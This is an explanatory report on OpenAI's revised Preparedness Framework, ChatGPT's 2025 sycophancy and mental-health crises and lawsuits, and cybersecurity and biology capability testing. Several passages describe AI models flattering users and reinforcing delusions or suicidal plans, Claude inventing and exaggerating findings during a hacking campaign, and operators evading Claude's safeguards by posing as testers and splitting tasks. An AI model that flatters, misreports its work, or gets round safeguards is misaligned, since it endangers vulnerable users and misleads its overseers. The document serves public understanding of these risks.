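
Both the 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above medium. The change is smaller than this suggests, because the old ceiling applied to the score after safeguards. Under the 2023 version, safeguards were good enough if they brought the score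 down to medium or lower on a published but rough scale. Since 2025, the SAG and the chief executive have judged whether safeguards are good enough.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI no longer tests how persuasive its models are before releasing them. Its recent models had risen to medium risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The old rules allowed release at medium, but at the next level up OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk first.

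OpenAI said it removed the persuasion category mainly because many of the problems of AI persuasion needed solutions across society, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content, and because persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle these risks through its written rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

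An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found this reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn cited researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that talking with a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories.

Other experts disagreed. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Bogen worried more generally about companies downgrading risks just as their models seem close to posing them.

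In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion by AI models partly needs a response from society, but did not think this got OpenAI "off the hook". He pointed to the company's 2023 description of the critical level of persuasion risk, which said that a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

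OpenAI has a fair case for taking persuasion off the tracked list, since there is no agreed test for it and the harm from a manipulated election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. But OpenAI did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It also took nuclear and radiological threats off the list, but made them a Research Category and promised further work on threat models and tests, whereas it removed persuasion from the framework altogether. Mowshowitz reported that he asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the change, and its response recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a Research Category.

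OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in response to legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories. The company called its approach "exploratory", set no risk levels, and repeated that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

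### Fewer tests of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A criminal group that could fine-tune a general model on thousands of working exploits might get a far better hacking tool. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI therefore promised to test versions it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question.

In the second version of the framework, OpenAI still promises to test a model that almost never refuses, but makes further training depend on how much access outsiders will have. It gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. OpenAI also wrote that a model fine-tuned from one below the High capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly.

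Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". But he was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that doing so was probably a lot of work and not strictly required.

OpenAI reasons that a test should match what an attacker could do. A person who uses ChatGPT through a browser cannot retrain the model, so a result from a retrained version would overstate the danger. But under the framework, allowing customers to fine-tune an existing model counts as a change that may require a new assessment.

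This reasoning is weaker for theft. A thief with the weights can fine-tune the model as freely as someone who downloaded it legally, and OpenAI requires its strictest security only for models that reach High. A model might test just below High without fine-tuning and well above it afterwards. OpenAI would then protect it less strictly because its tests had left out the fine-tuning a thief would do first.

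Adler argued this at greater length in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. In the discussion of that post, one participant objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when a company releases it, because outsiders keep improving the software around it. The person who replied conceded this, but pointed out that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and do not seem to test those either.

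OpenAI did apply its rule when it prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method and sent 17 recommendations to the researchers and the SAG. OpenAI kept the review narrow and accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. Still, the episode shows that OpenAI can do the kind of testing Adler wanted when it thinks the level of access calls for it.

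### The clause on rival developers

The third disputed change lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

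OpenAI's argument is about marginal risk, the danger that its model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still hinder legitimate users.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said of the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

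The conditions are stricter than these reactions imply. OpenAI included the last one specifically to avoid a race to the bottom, but it doesn't fully prevent one. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 of every 100 attempted attacks and a careless rival's stopped 40, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 50 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same policy could do the same, leaving three poorly protected models instead of one. The requirement about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, since it would at least let outsiders argue with the decision.

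Rivals' behaviour can influence a release even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause, because the baseline risk from other companies' models is one of the four factors the SAG considers when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not then have to announce that it has given this factor weight, or show that its safeguards are better than anyone else's.

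## ChatGPT and users' mental health in 2025

When Altman announced the vacancy, he wrote that 2025 had given "a preview" of how models could affect people's mental health. That year OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users, reporters found dozens of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot, and bereaved families sued the company. OpenAI also estimated that in a typical week more than a million users had conversations that suggested suicidal planning.

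One early sign came in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked his deputies to look into the emails, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. At that time the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for users in psychological distress.

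Some employees had worried about this for years. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to offer chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

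### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of truth or the user's interest. It can result from training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, developers use several reward signals to score the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For an April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

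The weighting of these signals can determine whether a model learns to flatter. In a hypothetical example, a user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 3 for likely approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and approval 20%, the frank answer earns 7.0 and the flattering one 5.8. If the two count equally, the frank answer earns 5.5 and the flattering one 7.0, so the model learns to flatter. OpenAI similarly believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

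OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions. When the company tested the finalists on a small number of users, they preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on April 25.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI conceded that the launch was "the wrong call". Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

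Users complained immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback may not have fully fixed ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted the restored version, from late March, among those updates. If they are right, a milder form of the problem could have lasted into the summer.

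HH had also scored well on safety tests. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and the Preparedness tests, where they applied, measured abilities such as helping with a cyberattack. Sycophancy is a tendency rather than an ability, and it appears when ordinary people make harmless requests. In May OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement.

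### Long conversations, memory and emotional reliance

Many of the worst cases involved people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over weeks or months. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post of August 26, 2025, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

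OpenAI did not explain why this happens. A likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of messages in one mood can outweigh what it learned in training. Long conversations also give any safeguard more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, a person who received 300 replies in a day would have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one that was unsafe.

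Sometimes ChatGPT does not recognise the danger. In OpenAI's example, a person who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells the model that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The model may treat this as play and subtly reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity.

ChatGPT can also remember details from earlier conversations, so a new one may not give the user a fresh start. If someone has insisted for weeks that his neighbours are spying on him, the model may treat this as background information in later conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

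Emotional reliance is harder to separate from ordinary use, since many people find ChatGPT comforting and come to no harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described worrying reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. One suspected route is a cycle in which a lonely person spends more time with the chatbot and less with friends, becomes lonelier, and returns to the chatbot. Sycophancy would make this cycle easier to enter, because the chatbot would agree with the person when friends might not.

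### The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use

OpenAI had some evidence on reliance before the April update. In late 2024 its researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies, which they published the following spring.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names. No human read the text. The researchers concentrated on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode heavily. Most of these users rarely or never set off most of the classifiers, but the top tenth did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The team also received 4,076 survey replies. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did showed more affection in their conversations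 and sought more support.

This study could not establish whether ChatGPT or something else in users' lives made them more attached. The second study was a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. They used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. Each group combined a type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open).

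People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and had more trouble controlling their use. Among people who spent the same amount of time with it, those who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

The link with heavy use is the finding most relevant to the later cases, but it is only a correlation, because participants were randomly assigned a chatbot but chose how long to talk to it. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become both lonelier and more talkative. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have come from the holidays. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest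 user just under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT all evening.

Sandhini Agarwal, who by then chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), co-wrote both papers, so OpenAI was aware of the question. But on May 2 it wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for deploying models.

### The reported crises and OpenAI's estimates

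Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT assured a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, and convinced an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. The press called such cases "AI psychosis", a term that *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* pointed out is not a formal diagnosis. Nearly all the cases reported there involved ChatGPT, but it was also the most widely used chatbot.

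Such reporting can show in detail how a person's beliefs and a chatbot's replies developed together, but not how common the problem is, because reporters find only the people who come forward or leave public traces. OpenAI could search its own traffic, and on October 27 it published estimates of the shares of users affected in a typical week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied those shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

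| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

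The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. In an invented example, if 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania and OpenAI's software finds 80% of them, it correctly flags 320,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everybody else, that adds about 240,000. The total is 560,000, the same as in the table, but more than two-fifths are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its estimates might change materially.

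Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, as Platformer noted, and many of them use ChatGPT. A person in crisis may turn to it because it is available at any hour. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to compare users with similar people who do not use it, or follow the same people from before they started, and it did neither. Its sample also dates from after the release of GPT-5 in August, so it does not measure what happened in the spring, when the most sycophantic versions were in use.

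For the same reasons, the figures do not rule out harm from ChatGPT. A chatbot might make an existing illness much worse without changing the number of people with symptoms. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of them would not be counted as having psychosis or mania unless they became seriously ill.

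### The lawsuits filed by December 2025

By mid-December OpenAI faced at least nine lawsuits over harm to users' mental health or its consequences. The cases were at an early stage, and the accounts of ChatGPT's behavior below are the plaintiffs' allegations unless otherwise stated.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. OpenAI's systems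 allegedly marked 377 messages as self-harm content, Fortune (2025) reported. If so, the company's software was detecting signs of distress when its investigators were not looking for them.

The lawyers also blame changes in OpenAI's written rules. They allege that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse questions about self-harm with one to make the user feel heard and to stay in the conversation. They say it then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. OpenAI, however, says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond with empathy and withhold instructions for self-harm. A flat refusal may leave a person in crisis feeling dismissed, which is a good reason for empathy, but it matters more whether ChatGPT kept to its other rules as the conversation continued.

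In a court filing on November 25, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to the filing, Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product and cited its terms of use, according to an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

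OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The full record may well change how some exchanges look. But the hundred referrals do not rebut the family's main claim, since OpenAI had said that ChatGPT can recommend a hotline early in a conversation and fail later.

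The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco on November 6. According to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), four concerned people aged 17 to 48 who had died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other three described their own delusions or other psychological harm. One of them, Allan Brooks of Ontario, had used ChatGPT as a tool for more than two years when, he alleges, it changed without warning and drew him into delusions. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*).

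These plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of GPT-4o safety testing into a week to launch before Google's Gemini, and that the Preparedness team later admitted the process had been rushed. Mądry led the team at the time of the testing. More time for Preparedness would not necessarily have helped these users. Apart from persuasion, the team's tests covered weapons, hacking and autonomous models, and none of them measured what months of conversation might do to a vulnerable person.

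The ninth suit was the first to connect a chatbot to a homicide. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft on December 11, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was watching him. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that Soelberg had posted hours of video of his chats, in which the chatbot told him that he was not mentally ill and that others were conspiring against him.

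The videos are evidence of sycophancy that does not depend on what either side's lawyers say. They do not show any discussion of killing his mother or himself, and the estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full history. OpenAI expressed sympathy in a statement and listed its safety improvements, but did not address the merits. According to OpenAI, a California court coordinated some of the mental-health cases into a single proceeding in 2026.

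### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes in the summer, when it began reminding users to take breaks in long sessions. It also acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5, which became the default model in August, was less prone to agree with everything users said.

On September 2, a week after the Raine suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days. Parents would be able to link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. These controls help only families that link their accounts, so the company was also building a system to estimate whether a user was under 18 and automatically move minors to a more protected version, as OpenAI (2025) explained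 that October.

In late September, OpenAI began testing a system that passes individual messages on sensitive subjects to a model better suited to them, even if the user has chosen another. Some users objected strongly to losing GPT-4o in the middle of a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

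OpenAI announced a council of outside experts on October 14. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, the eight initial members had backgrounds in psychology, psychiatry and technology design. Some had already advised OpenAI informally, including on how to word the alerts to parents. The council could not block a product, and OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for its decisions. In December, the company also invited outside researchers to apply for grants to study AI and mental health, with up to $2 million available.

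The change with the most evidence behind it is a GPT-5 update that OpenAI deployed on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. OpenAI then scored the August and October versions on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area, and had clinicians compare the new version with GPT-4o.

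| Area | Answers that met OpenAI's standard, August version | Same, October version | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The gains are large, but the automated scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own guidelines, and none of the figures measure whether users fared better. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on these scores, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations.

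Outside testers also found improvement. Nina Vasan, director of a Stanford lab that worked with the nonprofit Common Sense Media to compare the two models, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. But it could not pick up harmful patterns over longer conversations, where the most serious failures had reportedly occurred.

In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for future models. Heidecke's Safety Systems department did much of this work. The tests had no equivalent of the High and Critical thresholds, so OpenAI had not said in advance what result would stop it from releasing a model.

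The company was also under pressure to make ChatGPT warmer again. Some users called GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions, including a ban on erotic conversations for adults. That month, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

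## Computer-security and biological capabilities by the end of 2025

The second challenge Altman named was that models were "beginning to find critical vulnerabilities" in computer systems. Rogelberg reported that Altman wanted help giving defenders the most advanced abilities while keeping attackers from using them, and deciding how to release biological capabilities. By then a security engineer had used an OpenAI model to find previously unknown flaws in React, a toolkit for building websites. OpenAI had been treating its newest models as High in biology for five months, but none of its models had reached High in cybersecurity. Models released in 2026 have since surpassed these results.

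### How people find and exploit a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a hospital's website lets patients download their letters, and each letter has a number in its web address. The programmer required patients to log in but forgot to check that the letter they request is their own. A patient who changes 5012 to 5013 in the address can read a stranger's letter.

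A security engineer might find this mistake by reading the code or trying unusual requests. For other kinds of flaw, she might use fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for odd behaviour. Most oddities are harmless, so she has to prove that this one matters. She creates two test patients, logs in as one and downloads the other's letter, which is already a simple exploit. A thief would go further and write a script to download all 90,000 letters, slowly enough to escape notice, and then search them for anything that opens a way into the hospital's other systems.

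Security engineers and thieves do the same work up to the point of proving that a flaw can be exploited, so people call the skill dual-use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists fuzzing and adapting exploits among the techniques that criminals can use for theft or disruption. Defenders need the same techniques to check repairs and train staff, so a model that knew nothing about exploits would be little use to them.

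Defenders and attackers may not benefit equally from AI models' computer-security capabilities. An engineer protecting a hospital can read its code and fix it before anyone attacks, but she has to find every serious flaw, while a thief needs only one. Publishing a fix is also risky, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and look for hospitals that have not updated. OpenAI said it wanted its models to give defenders a significant advantage, but nobody knew in 2025 whether they would.

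### The December warning and the test scores

OpenAI issued its warning on December 10, 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company expected its models to keep improving quickly, so it was planning as if each new one could reach a High level of cybersecurity capability. Its main evidence was that the share of capture-the-flag puzzles its models could solve rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November.

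These puzzles come from security competitions. The organiser hides a token, called the "flag", behind a deliberately flawed program or server, and contestants retrieve it to prove they have broken in. OpenAI used publicly available puzzles that required professional-level skill and at least two linked steps, and gave the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools. The puzzles suit automatic testing because success depends only on whether the model has retrieved the flag.

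OpenAI's scoring was generous, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would have about a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts (1 − 0.9^12). This scoring makes more sense for an attacker who can retry easily than for one whose failed attempts would alert the victim.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that the puzzles test isolated skills along a scripted path. They do not show whether a model could plan a whole campaign, deceive employees or adapt when defenders respond, so OpenAI also used two other tests.

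| Test | What the model had to do | Result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Retrieve a hidden token from a flawed program or server | 76%, with 12 attempts at each puzzle | Isolated skills and scripted paths |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their code | 80%, with one attempt at each | Web applications only |
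| Cyber Range | Carry out an attack of several steps on a simulated network | Six of eight scenarios, and part of a seventh | No defenders, and less clutter than a real network |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5 solved none of the simulated networks unaided in August. The company attributed much of the later improvement to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after filling its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Hacking often requires trying many routes and reading long logs, so a model that loses track after an hour is at a serious disadvantage.

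The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistency. It judged the model too inconsistent and said excellent results on all three tests would be necessary for High but not sufficient. The SAG also recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards.

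*ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that either scores this good should trigger the next level of concern or OpenAI needed harder tests. The SAG in effect took the second view. That is defensible, given how much the tests left out, but it meant that as OpenAI's models approached the threshold, no score on the existing tests could have settled whether they had reached it.

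In outside testing, the security firm Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better at hacking than GPT-5, and perhaps slightly worse. The newer model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. But Irregular had not made full use of compaction. When it tested the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, it turned compaction on and allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge. The average success rate in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 80%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges this time. Some of that gain must come from the newer model, but the difference in set-up probably explains a good part of it. Each success in this category cost an average of $5.90 in model usage fees.

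OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on December 18, nine days before Altman's post. It had the company's best capture-the-flag score so far, but it solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which require a model to plan, stay within constraints and recover from mistakes. OpenAI again judged that its model was below the High threshold for cybersecurity.

The British government published independent evidence on the same day (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of the institute's tests of more than 30 models from various developers. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete security tasks normally requiring over ten years of human experience. It estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every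 eight months or faster. These findings support OpenAI's claim of rapid progress and don't depend on the puzzles OpenAI chose.

### Flaws found in real software

OpenAI had also built a tool for defenders. *Introducing Aardvark*, the company's October 2025 announcement, describes an agent based on GPT-5 that reads a whole codebase and writes a threat model for it. Aardvark then checks each code change, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and attaches a proposed fix for a person to review.

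In tests on codebases with known or planted flaws, Aardvark found 92% of them. OpenAI did not say how many false alarms it raised, which matters just as much because engineers will soon stop reading the reports if most are false. Triggering each flaw before reporting it should reduce false alarms. Ten flaws that Aardvark found in open-source software had been listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. That is few compared with the more than 40,000 reported in 2024, but these were flaws in real programs. OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security in March 2026.

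A case from December shows how much help a model still needed. Early that month, the maintainers of React disclosed a critical flaw known as React2Shell. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the digital-wallet company Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other programming agents to try to understand the flaw and check the fix (MacPherson, 2025, *Finding React vulnerabilities as part of our security work at Privy*).

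According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), MacPherson first asked the model to examine the React2Shell patch and identify the flaw it fixed. When this and a larger number of varied prompts failed, he guided the model through building a local test environment, considering where an attacker could get in, and fuzzing. While working on React2Shell, the model turned up unexpected behaviour that led, within a week, to previously unknown vulnerabilities, at least one of which could expose a website's source code. MacPherson reported them privately, and the React team published three vulnerabilities on December 11.

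This is good evidence for Altman's claim that models were beginning to find serious flaws. "Beginning" was accurate because the model worked quickly and persistently but relied on MacPherson to choose the target, change the method when it failed, and recognise what was worth pursuing. OpenAI told the story while launching a product, but the flaws are public. An attacker with MacPherson's skill could have followed the same steps and kept the flaws secret.

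### An attack that used a rival's model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

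The operators chose the targets, and copies of Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

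During the attack, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, and most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that Claude can automate known methods than that it can find new flaws. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company could see only what happened on its own service. Still, it had little obvious reason to exaggerate what criminals had achieved with its product, other than the attention such reports attract.

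The operators got past Claude's safety training by saying they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. This exploited the dual-use problem. A request to check whether a password works could come from a hired tester or a spy, and a model given only that request cannot easily distinguish them. Refusing both would block legitimate security testing.

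In addition to model refusals, OpenAI planned to watch for suspicious activity across its products, block answers or send requests to a less capable model, and have outside experts attack all its defences together. It was also starting an invitation-only scheme to give vetted security professionals fuller access to its models. Checking someone's identity and record is better than trusting a claim in a prompt, but a volunteer who maintains an important program may have no formal record to show. OpenAI's offer of free Aardvark scans for selected open-source projects would help some of these volunteers.

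### The first High designation in biology

OpenAI had given a similar warning about biology on June 18, 2025, when it said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability level. The reasoning about biological data that helps a scientist design a vaccine could also help a person with little training recreate a known threat. Anyone attempting this would still need a laboratory and materials, which an attacker writing software does not need.

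OpenAI could also be stricter in biology than in computer security. It trained its models to give the general public broad explanations but withhold detailed laboratory instructions, and it intended to give vetted institutions fuller access. The same policy would be much more disruptive in computer security, where ordinary programmers need detailed help every day. OpenAI told Axios that its biological safeguards needed "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

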